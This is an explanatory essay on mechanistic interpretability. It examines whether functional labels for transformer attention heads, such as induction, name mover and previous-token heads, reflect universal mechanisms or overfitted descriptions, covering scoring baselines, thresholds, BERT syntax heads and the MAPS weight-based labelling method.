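# Functional labels for attention heads: do they name universal mechanisms or overfitted descriptions?

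## What an attention head computes and what a label on it claims

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Each head moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads; Mistral-7B, a larger open model, has 1,024. Training adjusts all the weights together until the model predicts text well, and no engineer assigns a head its job. Afterwards, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, try to work out what individual heads do. When they think they know, they give the head a name such as "induction head" or "name mover".

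A name of this sort is a functional label. Some labels seem to describe a function that appears almost every time a model is trained. Others may fit only the sentences a researcher tested, or only the one trained copy of the model they studied. The evidence needed to tell these cases apart depends on what the label means, which depends on what a head computes.

### One row of attention, worked through

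A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts a running total at the token's position, and every layer reads from the total and adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because the layers pass all their information to each other through it and it does no processing itself. At the end, the model converts the total at each position into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

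At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These vectors are much shorter than the residual stream vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. To fill in the row for one token, the head computes a score for each position it can read by taking the dot product of the token's query with that position's key. In GPT-type models, a token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Most implementations then divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Finally, a function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the row adds up to 1.

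If the third token of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 0 against the first token, the second token and itself, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, which add up to 1 before rounding. These weights are one row of the head's attention pattern. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 10 and 10 would give the same row. Raising the first score from 2 to 5 would give the first token nearly 99 percent of the weight.

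A head's attention weights at each token must sum to 1, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a fixed position such as the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that the head moved useful information.

The information the head moves comes from the values. The head takes their weighted average, here 0.79 times the first token's value plus 0.11 times each of the other two. It then multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the third position.

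### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. If x holds the residual stream vectors of all the tokens, the attention pattern is

`A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)`

and the head's output at position i is

`h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j`

where W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the query, key, value and output matrices. The product of the query and key matrices is the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. The product of the output and value matrices is the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes once it attends there. In this formulation a researcher could multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix, multiply W_K by the transposed inverse, and change every query and key in the head without changing a single output. So it makes little sense to ask what one query vector means taken alone. The products are what a label has to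 describe.

Elhage and colleagues also give a thought experiment for distinguishing the two circuits, in which you run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified models they studied, which have only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to attend.

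A head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, a production model, shows the split between the QK and OV circuits. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined how this head processes a rhyming text, where it attends from the word "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The usual induction rule, which matches an earlier copy of the same word, cannot explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. Tracing the attention score back to interpretable features showed that the QK circuit was matching on the "ee" sound at the end of the line. The OV circuit copied the line break, just as it would in literal induction. The attention pattern alone would not have shown what the OV circuit did.

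### Why "head 5.3" names nothing in a second model

All the heads in a layer have the same shape and receive the same input, and the layer adds their outputs together. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, therefore doesn't change what the network computes. The heads in a 12-head layer can be arranged in about 479 million ways that all give the same function. Training starts from random weights, so which slot ends up holding, say, an induction head depends on the random draw.

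"Head 5.3", meaning head 3 in layer 5, is therefore a position inside one trained model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means to say that two models have the same circuit if nothing ties a function to a position. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that the layer number carries more information than the head number because layers run in sequence. A head that depends on another head's output has to be in a later layer.

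To check a label on a second model, researchers therefore have to state what the head does and search for a head that does it, since they can't rely on its address. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) raise the practical question of whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. Equal accuracy would not show that they do, because quite different internal solutions can predict text equally well.

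### Pattern, operation, role

Someone who writes "this is an induction head" may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

The most modest claim is a description of the attention pattern, that on certain texts the head attends to certain tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes every head in Mistral-7B this way. It uses 100 passages from four Project Gutenberg novels, each 2,048 tokens long, and sorts each head's attention into twelve "operations" by where the source token sits: the token itself, the one before it, a band 9 to 16 tokens back, an induction target, and so on. With sinks left out, the twelve categories cover 82.7 percent of the attention. This is a useful map of where attention goes, but the word "operation" overstates it, because the sorting doesn't consider what the heads write. Trott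 is more careful with his "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. He calls the attention behaviour a necessary but not sufficient condition for saying that the head has that function.

A description of a head's operation covers its output as well as where it attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that came after the current token last time. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The common induction score measures only prefix matching. The output matters too because two heads can attend to the same word and do opposite things with it. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of research notes published online, illustrates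 this with a well-known example from GPT-2 small.

For example, one circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes name mover heads, which output the remaining name, and negative name mover heads, which write in the opposite direction and reduce the model's confidence in it. An attention heat map can show both kinds attending strongly to "Mary", so only the sign of what they write distinguishes them.

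A label also implies a causal role, meaning that some behaviour of the model depends on the head. This is a problem for the label "name mover", because the same circuit contains backup name movers, which do not normally move the name to the output but take over when a researcher ablates the regular ones. Ablating a head means replacing its output with zero, an average, or the output from another input. A backup head can evidently perform the operation, but whether it plays the causal role depends on what the other heads are doing at the time.

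In 2022, Olsson and colleagues were unusually explicit about the gap between a head's operation and its role. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Trott notes that researchers still dispute how directly induction heads are involved.

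The three assertions can be true or false in most combinations. A head may have the pattern without performing the operation, or it may perform the operation even though the model works just as well without it. Evidence for one assertion is therefore at best weak evidence about the others.

### What "functional primitive" adds

Many papers go further and call head functions primitives. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), for example, describes the known head types as a "diverse taxonomy of specialized computational primitives". Calling an operation a primitive implies that it is simple and that the model reuses it as a building block in different tasks. A head that copied names only in sentences about drinks and stores would still perform an operation, but nobody should call that operation a primitive.

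The best case for the term "primitive" comes from small models on artificial tasks. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) studies models trained on two tasks, one with numbers and one with letters, that both require following a chain of steps. The heads mostly perform a small set of recurring operations, including Index, which selects a token by its position, and Retrieval, which selects a token by what it is. The paper proves, for a single layer with a common method of encoding position, that Index has to work by position and Retrieval by content. The models solve the number task by repeated indexing and the letter task by repeated retrieval, which is how primitives should work, as a few parts that combine. But the two tasks have the same structure and the models still solve them with different parts, so similar outward behaviour does not guarantee a shared primitive.

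A separate assumption is that the single head is the right unit for such parts. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on redesigning attention layers, takes the optimistic view that heads are "meaningful functional units", and cites the GPT-2 small circuit, which has 26 heads in seven classes, as the standard worked example. But some heads are polysemantic, meaning that one head carries out several unrelated behaviours. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the heads it named are polysemantic. A primitive may occupy part of a head or span several heads.

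These are the labels that turn up most often:

- Previous-token head: attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward.
- Induction head: finds the last occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then.
- Name mover head: attends to a name earlier in the sentence and raises its probability as the next token.
- Successor head: takes a token from an ordered series and promotes the next one, as from "Monday" to "Tuesday".
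- Copy suppression head: lowers the probability of a token that has already appeared in the text. The label comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*.
- Function vector head: reads a prompt containing worked examples and writes a vector that stands for the task. Adding that vector in another context can set off the same task there.

The list mixes the three kinds of assertion freely. "Previous-token" describes a pattern, "successor" an operation, and "function vector" is close to a role.

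### The universality hypothesis

A label can apply to language models in general only if separately trained models learn the same functions. Before the transformer existed, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether image-recognition networks learn the same things internally. The study trained four copies of a network from different random starting points, and all four scored between 58.65 and 58.84 percent on the standard test. Because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, the researchers paired each unit in one network with the most closely correlated unit in the same layer of another. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, while others had a correlation of only about 0.3. The researchers concluded that networks learn a shared core of features plus some that appear in one network but not another.

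Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made this an explicit hypothesis in *Zoom In*. They called it universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, and listed it as the third of three "speculative claims". Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that they had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several families of vision network. They also explained that correlation would not be enough to prove universality, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector will fire on many of the same pictures even though they detect different things. Similarly, two heads with similar attention patterns may compute different things.

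"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that universality, in its strongest form, would allow a "periodic table" of features that researchers could catalogue once and look up in any model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one by one and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, common principles exist, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. As a test case, they trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In that example, the network is given two rearrangements and has to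 name the result of doing one after the other.

The networks consistently learned the same general method: they turned each element into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and chose the answer that best fitted the product. Several different sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, can be used for this, alone or in any combination. The most closely studied network used two of the six nontrivial sets tracked for the rearrangement group. Networks differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order, depending on the random seed or the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues read this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form.

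The distinction also applies to attention heads, although these networks were tiny and their task had a known catalogue of solutions, which language lacks. Under the strong form, every training run would produce an induction head with equivalent QK and OV circuits. Under the weak form, every trained model would be able to continue a repeated sequence, but the mechanism could differ, perhaps using one head in one model and three in another. Later work has found some head functions repeatedly across training runs, but in 2026 Bali and colleagues still described the question of which form holds as unresolved.

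### Three ways to overfit a label

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits chance features of its sample and fails on new data. A label for an attention head can overfit in the same way, to any of three samples.

A label can overfit to the prompts when a researcher studies a head on only one narrow task and names it after that task. The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 got its name from multiple-choice questions, and the label was accurate for those but far too narrow. When Luger and colleagues looked at the ordinary text on which the head was most active, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. Their best guess was that the head has a broader function, helping the model repeat earlier content by picking out what the model is about to mention.

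A label can overfit to one training run, so that it correctly describes a head in the model studied, on any text, but a retrained copy has no such head. The label is still useful to someone auditing a single deployed model, but not to someone drawing a general lesson. In a medical example from Bali and colleagues, a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease should not count as an account of the disease until it also appears in models trained from other random starting weights. Otherwise, the circuit may reflect the initial weights and nothing about the disease.

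A label can also overfit to the analyst's own search. Suppose an analyst compares each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with 20 candidate descriptions, and a head with no function at all would pass any given comparison one time in a hundred. The 2,880 comparisons would then produce about 29 matches by chance alone, and each would look like a discovery if the analyst left out the 2,851 failures. Real searches are less mechanical, which probably makes the problem worse, because the analyst can also adjust the metric, the threshold and the wording of the label after seeing the heads. Testing on new prompts and new training runs exposes this overfitting only if the analyst fixes the label and the threshold beforehand. A more direct check is to repeat the whole search on a null model, a comparison network known to lack the function, and count how many labels it yields.

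## Labelling a head from where it attends

Most labels start from the attention pattern, because a single run of the model gives the patterns of all its heads. A researcher picks a pattern, such as attention to the previous token, and some text to run through the model. They give each head one score for how closely its attention weights match the pattern, choose a threshold, and label every head that scores above it.

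Labelling a head from where it attends takes little compute. Trott used a laptop to score every head in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. But a score means little until the researcher knows what a head with no function would score on the same text, and that baseline varies a lot.

### The previous-token score

For a sentence of n tokens, Trott's score for a head is

`R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_{i=2}^{n} A(i, i−1)`

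where A(i, i−1) is the weight that token i puts on the token before it. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has nothing before it. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the previous token. Trott preferred it to a ratio of previous-token attention to self-attention, because the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

But the plain average also needs a baseline. In a GPT-type model, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token a weight of 1/2 at the second token, 1/3 at the third, and so on. These weights average about 0.32 over a 5-token sentence and about 0.14 over 20 tokens. A score of 0.3 is therefore slightly below the baseline on the short sentence and about twice the baseline on the longer one.

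Some heads do spread their attention almost evenly. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found some in the lower layers of BERT, a 2018 Google model in which each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. These heads typically put at most 10 percent of their attention on any single word.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) built this baseline into their score in *The heads hypothesis*. The score is the average attention weight on the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, divided by the average weight on all tokens in the text. Evenly spread attention scores 1, whatever the length of the text. They designed the score for BERT. In a GPT-type model, the baseline has to be calculated separately for each attending token, because early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to.

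A head can score above an even spread without specializing in the previous token. Suppose a head's weights halve with each step back from the current token. It always attends most to the current token, yet its previous-token score over 20 tokens is about 0.26, nearly double the score for an even spread. "Previous-token head" would be the wrong name for it, because it favors recent text in general.

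### The induction score

To score induction heads, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict such text, so almost the only clue to the next token is what followed the current token in an earlier copy. If the sequence begins "lamp river seven", an induction head should attend from the second "lamp" to the first "river". The prefix-matching score is the average attention to such targets. They averaged this score over 10 sequences.

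The score expected by chance depends even more on the text here. If a block of 4 random tokens appears twice, with no start token, the second copy fills positions 5 to 8. A head that spreads its attention evenly then gives its targets weights of 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, which average about 0.16. With a block of 50 tokens, the same head scores about 0.014. At a threshold of 0.1, a head with no function would count as an induction head on the short block but not on the long one.

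A head could also get a perfect score without doing induction. If every block has 25 tokens, the target in the previous copy is always 24 tokens back, so the head could simply attend 24 tokens back regardless of content. This would be an odd thing for a model to learn, but it is easy to rule out by varying the block length.

The scores of real heads form a continuum. Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset of heads that score far above chance, but the distribution is less sharp in their larger models, where the choice of threshold matters more.

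### Two definitions of an induction head

A high induction score is one of two definitions that researchers use for the same term. Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads as a mechanism, in models with two layers of attention and nothing else. On the text "lamp river ... lamp", the mechanism runs as follows:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "lamp" into the residual stream at "river".
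2. At the second "lamp", the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches keys carrying that information, so it attends to "river".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of "river".

Researchers say two heads compose when the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. Induction needs composition because an attention score depends only on the two positions involved. Without the earlier head, nothing at "river" records which token came before it, so ordinary one-layer models do not form induction heads.

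Olsson and colleagues wanted to study larger models, which also contain MLPs (blocks that process each position separately) and whose weights are much harder to analyse. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Under this definition, any head that does prefix matching and copying counts as an induction head, regardless of which circuit produces that behaviour.

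*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an online essay, argues that people conflate the two definitions. They learn the two-head mechanism from the small models, then assume it explains a head in a large model when they know only that the head scored well. The criticism is fair, since Olsson and colleagues themselves describe induction that works differently.

Researchers saw evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head, which is not a previous-token head, attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. Researchers also built models in which each key is a learned blend of a token's own key and the key of the token before it. This blend replaces the previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can do induction. In both cases,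 a head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without the original two-head mechanism.

It is less clear that a head with the mechanism always shows the behaviour, as the essay claims in a footnote. That seems right for a head that does little else, but its measured score can still be low. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the start token out of their copying test, and they note that without one, some heads that do prefix matching on real text get anomalously low scores. A head could also share half of the mechanism, composing with a previous-token head to find its target, but fail the copying test because it writes something other than the target token.

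Even in small models, the textbook rule for induction heads is incomplete. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by ablating the previous-token head, so that label was nearly complete. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens added another 10 percent.

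The behavioural definition has the opposite weakness, because it groups together heads that do different jobs. The essay cites four heads in GPT-2 small that rank in the top 10 percent for both prefix matching and copying. Two are name movers in the circuit for sentences about John and Mary, and the other two are induction heads whose output reaches the name movers through intermediate heads. The essay suggests that heads with richer functions on ordinary text may fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to use.

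### Grammar in BERT's heads

Before the work on induction heads, some of the best-known labels were grammatical. In a dependency analysis of a sentence, nearly every word has a grammatical parent. For example, an object's parent is its verb, and an article's parent is its noun. Clark and colleagues tested how well each of the 144 heads in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, picked out these parents. For each word, they took the other word that the head attended to most as the predicted parent, then checked the predictions against hand-annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles.

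Many relations are easy to guess from position alone. For example, an adjective usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, such as "always guess the next word". *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, using different text. It added a second baseline, the best head in a BERT-large with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses in the two studies.

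| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Best fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | Most common offset | Random weights, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner ("the") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

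The direct-object result is strong. The best head beats the best offset by about 46 points in both studies, which used different text and different sizes of BERT. Choosing the best of hundreds of heads can't explain the gap, because the same search in a random network reaches at most 12.9 percent.

The adjective result shows why the choice of baseline matters. In BERT-large, 84 percent is far above the 11.1 percent for random weights, but much closer to the 78.7 percent from guessing by position alone. Clark and colleagues' most accurate head finds the verb for particles, such as "up" in "give up", 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for a fixed offset. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head beats the offset by only 0.2 points. Calling either of these a grammatical head would claim much more than the comparison supports.

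Clark and colleagues also found a head that links different mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, close to the 69 percent of a simple rule-based system. But no head did well across all grammatical relations. The best one found the right parent for 34.5 percent of words, against 26.3 percent for always guessing the next word. A small classifier that combined the attention of all the heads with information about the words reached 77 percent, which suggests the grammatical information is spread over many heads.

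Htut and colleagues confirmed the specialist heads but were more sceptical, concluding that attention weights may reveal little of the grammar that BERT is known to have learned. When they built complete sentence trees from single heads, the results barely beat a trivial tree that attaches each word to its neighbour, even though their method started with the correct root of the sentence and the trivial tree did not. They also tested RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT that outperforms it on many language tasks. Its best head for determiners scored 74.4 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for BERT's, so a better model does not necessarily have a cleaner grammatical head.

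Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads in translation models, but their accuracy varied with the training data. The best head for attending from a verb to its subject was right 45 percent of the time in a model trained on a standard English-Russian translation dataset, and 77 percent of the time in a model trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues guess that subtitles force the model to track subjects because they mix "I", "you" and "she" far more. All these studies measured where heads attend and not what they write, so they only support labels for attention patterns.

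### Heads at rest

Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of each passage. This token appears only twice in a 128-token input, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention. They speculate that heads use it as a "no-op", a place to attend when their function doesn't apply. The behavior of the head that best identifies direct objects fits this. It attends from an object to its verb, but from words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Changes in attention to the separator also had little effect on BERT's output.

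In GPT-type models, the first token often plays this role, acting as an attention sink. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model in which heads that do not focus on the relevant token must focus on irrelevant ones. Softmax-1, a variant that lets a row of attention weights sum to less than 1, reduced this misplaced attention.

Resting can make a head's score too low or too high. A head that attends perfectly to its target on one token in ten, and rests on the first token otherwise, gets an average score of 0.1. For this reason, researchers often leave out the tokens that heads rest on, and Clark, Htut and Voita all left out at least some of them. But then if a head puts 97 percent of its attention on the separator and 2 percent on the verb, the verb still counts as the head's main target. Clark and colleagues report that leaving out the special tokens made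 little difference to the accuracy of most heads. Even so, it is better to report both how often a head is active and how accurate it is when active.

### The same pattern with different output

The prefix-matching score does not measure what a head writes, so Olsson and colleagues added a copying score, which runs from −1 to 1. It measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. Three heads from their 40-layer model show why both scores are necessary. A head that copies text literally scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head that helps with translation scores 0.85 and 0.20, and one that matches abstract patterns scores 0.94 and 0.69.

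The translation head ranks above the literal copier as an induction head when judged by attention alone, although it copies much less. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, Singh (2026) treats it as well established that attention weights alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model uses.

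### Choosing the threshold

Researchers have not agreed on how strong an attention pattern must be before a head is named for it. Clark and colleagues identified four heads that put more than 50 percent of their attention on the previous token on average. Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. A head that always gives the previous token 30 percent of its attention, and every other token less, meets Voita's criterion but not Clark's. A head that attends entirely to the previous token 60 percent of the time, and elsewhere otherwise, averages 60 percent, which is enough for Clark's criterion, but it falls short of the 90 percent that Voita's requires.

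*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) found three previous-token heads with a median score of 93.5 percent, which almost any rule would accept. The choice of rule matters more for heads with middling scores. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if its accuracy is "at least 10% higher" than the positional baseline. Their best head for going from an adverb to its verb scored 52 percent against a baseline of 46. That is 13 percent higher in relative terms but only 6 percentage points higher, so whether the head counts as syntactic depends on whether the 10% is relative or absolute.

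A researcher who has already seen the scores can settle such questions in favour of the label, perhaps without noticing. In phrases like "the dog's tail", one of BERT's heads picks out the "'s", while the standard annotation marks "dog". Clark and colleagues openly counted the "'s" as correct when they reported 80.5 percent accuracy for possessives. Their reasoning is defensible, but it changes the definition of a correct answer to match the head's behaviour.

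The choice of score can also change the result. When Trott repeated his analysis with the ratio to self-attention, he reached the same findings about when previous-token heads appear in training, but different findings about where they sit in the model.

Pande and colleagues propose a statistical test to make labelling stricter. They found that a few unusual sentences can inflate a head's average score. One head averaged at least 3 on their scale, three times the score for evenly spread attention, but failed a test of whether its true mean exceeded 3. Under their rule, a head gets a label only if its mean is significantly above the threshold at the 5 percent level. This accounts for noise between sentences, but they acknowledge that the threshold is still subjective. Testing many heads also remains a problem. If all 144 heads in BERT-base had true means exactly at the threshold, about seven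 would still pass.

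## Labelling a head from its weights, and letting a language model write the label

A head's attention pattern depends on the text, so a label based on attention covers only what the head did on the text the researcher chose. The weights don't change with the text, and a researcher can multiply the right matrices together to work out what a head would write if it attended to any given word, without running the model. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) turned this idea into a method called MAPS and used it to label heads in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B.

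### From a weight matrix to pairs of words

MAPS uses only the OV circuit, which sets what a head writes. This circuit turns one residual stream vector into another, and a person can't read either of them directly. Elhelo and Geva therefore multiply the circuit on both sides by matrices that the model already has:

`M = E · W_VO · U`

Each row of E, the embedding matrix, is the starting vector of one token. W_VO is the OV circuit, and U, the unembedding matrix, turns a residual stream vector into logits. The product M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" estimates how much the head would directly raise the logit of "Paris" if it put all its attention on "France". Elhage and colleagues had already proposed this matrix, but other researchers mostly used it to confirm labels they had found by other methods.

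The estimate is approximate because every earlier layer adds something to the starting vector of "France" before a head halfway up the model reads it. For most of the models, Elhelo and Geva passed each starting vector through the first MLP to bring it closer to what later heads read. They skipped this step for Llama-3.1 70B because the results were better without it. That choice is reasonable, but it gives the analyst some freedom to adjust the method after seeing the output.

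### The relation score on five countries

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has some 2.5 billion entries for each head, far too many to read. Elhelo and Geva therefore begin with a relation, such as country to capital, and a list D of word pairs (s, t) that express it. The relation score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k highest entries in the row for s:

`φ(M) = (1 / |D|) · Σ_{(s,t) in D} 1[t is in the top k of row s]`

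The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the list has five countries, and an invented head ranks their capitals as follows.

| s | t | Rank of t in the row for s |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 |
| Chile | Santiago | 9 |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 30 |
| Norway | Oslo | 2,600 |

With k = 10, three of the five capitals count, so the score is 0.6. The same head would score 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.8 with k = 50. Elhelo and Geva used k = 10 for most relations, but 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. For copying, they used a stricter k of 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1. They also scored each relation in reverse, using the lowest entries in the row, to find heads that suppress the target word.

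They built lists for 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as a word to its first letter), knowledge, linguistic (such as an adjective to its comparative) and translation. They kept only pairs where both words are single tokens, which left 43 countries for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia, a family of open models.

### Why 15 percent

A head gets the label for a relation if it scores at least 15 percent. For the country-to-capital relation in Pythia, that means 5 capitals out of 32. This threshold seems low, and Elhelo and Geva worried that words like "France" and "Paris" might have such similar vectors that almost any matrix would link them. To check, they repeated the labelling with the OV circuits in each layer replaced by random matrices, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

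In five of the six models, no random matrix received a label. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that this test would also have justified a lower threshold, but they chose 15 percent so that a label would cover a substantial fraction of the pairs.

The random matrices are a good control for similar word vectors, but they don't rule out a head that promotes capitals indiscriminately. A GPT-2 head that gave the same ten capitals the highest scores whatever the country would be right for 10 of 43 countries, or 23 percent, and would get the label without matching any country to its own capital. In Llama-3.1, where k is 25 and the list has 45 countries, such a head could reach 56 percent. Indiscriminate promotion could not explain the best head in Pythia 12B, which scores 0.97. But 31 heads in that model have the country-to-capital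 label, and "promotes capitals" may describe those near the threshold more accurately.

### Testing the labels on the running model

Elhelo and Geva then checked whether the scores matched what heads output when the model runs. They put the source words into four short templates, such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last token into logits, and recomputed the relation score from them. In one version, they forced every head to attend only to the source word.

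In that version, the two scores correlate strongly across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B. The correlation is 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. Most relations reach at least 0.71, but product to company and occupation to workplace fall below 0.5. This is a fairly easy test because, with the attention forced, the result depends only on whether the vectors in E are a good stand-in for what the head reads.

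When the heads could attend freely, many correlations held up in Llama-3.1 8B but fell in other models. The correlation for copying dropped from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B, and for copying names from 0.97 to 0.70 in GPT-2 xl. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small shows why. Judged by its weights, it copies 88 percent of names. It copied only 23 percent when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92 percent when the prompt gave examples of names repeated after an arrow. The OV circuit correctly shows what this head can write, but whether the head writes it depends on where it attends, which is determined by the QK circuit that MAPS leaves out.

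Elhelo and Geva also ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last token of prompts such as "The capital of France is". They compared the effect of removing the heads that scored highest for a relation with the effect of removing random heads. The table gives the model's accuracy on some of these tasks.

| Relation | Pythia 12B, intact | Top-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Llama-3.1 70B, intact | Top-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
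|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

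When Elhelo and Geva removed 75 heads from Pythia 12B, its accuracy at naming countries' capitals fell to zero. The effect was specific to capitals, since accuracy on two control tasks stayed at about 0.9. But only 31 of the 75 heads had passed the 15 percent threshold for a label. Elhelo and Geva stopped removing heads once accuracy reached zero, so removing just the 31 labelled heads presumably left some correct answers. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of heads by score more than the 15 percent threshold.

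In Llama-3.1 the results are weaker. Removing 154 of the 70B model's 5,120 heads, chosen for their noun-to-pronoun scores, didn't change its accuracy on pronouns. In the 8B model, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation even rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97. Elhelo and Geva report that the damage still exceeded both the random and control baselines for 9 of 11 relations. Some relations do depend on very few heads. Removing 19 heads from the 8B model cut its accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. The pronoun heads may well promote the right pronoun when they attend to a noun, but the model evidently has other ways to get the answer.

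### Several labels on one head, and one label in several models

Because MAPS scores every head for every relation, one head can have several labels. In GPT-2 xl, 38 percent of the labelled heads implement relations from more than one of the four categories. The share is 29 percent in Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, 20 percent in both Pythia models and 11 percent in both Llama-3.1 models. These figures would be higher if they included heads that implement several relations from a single category.

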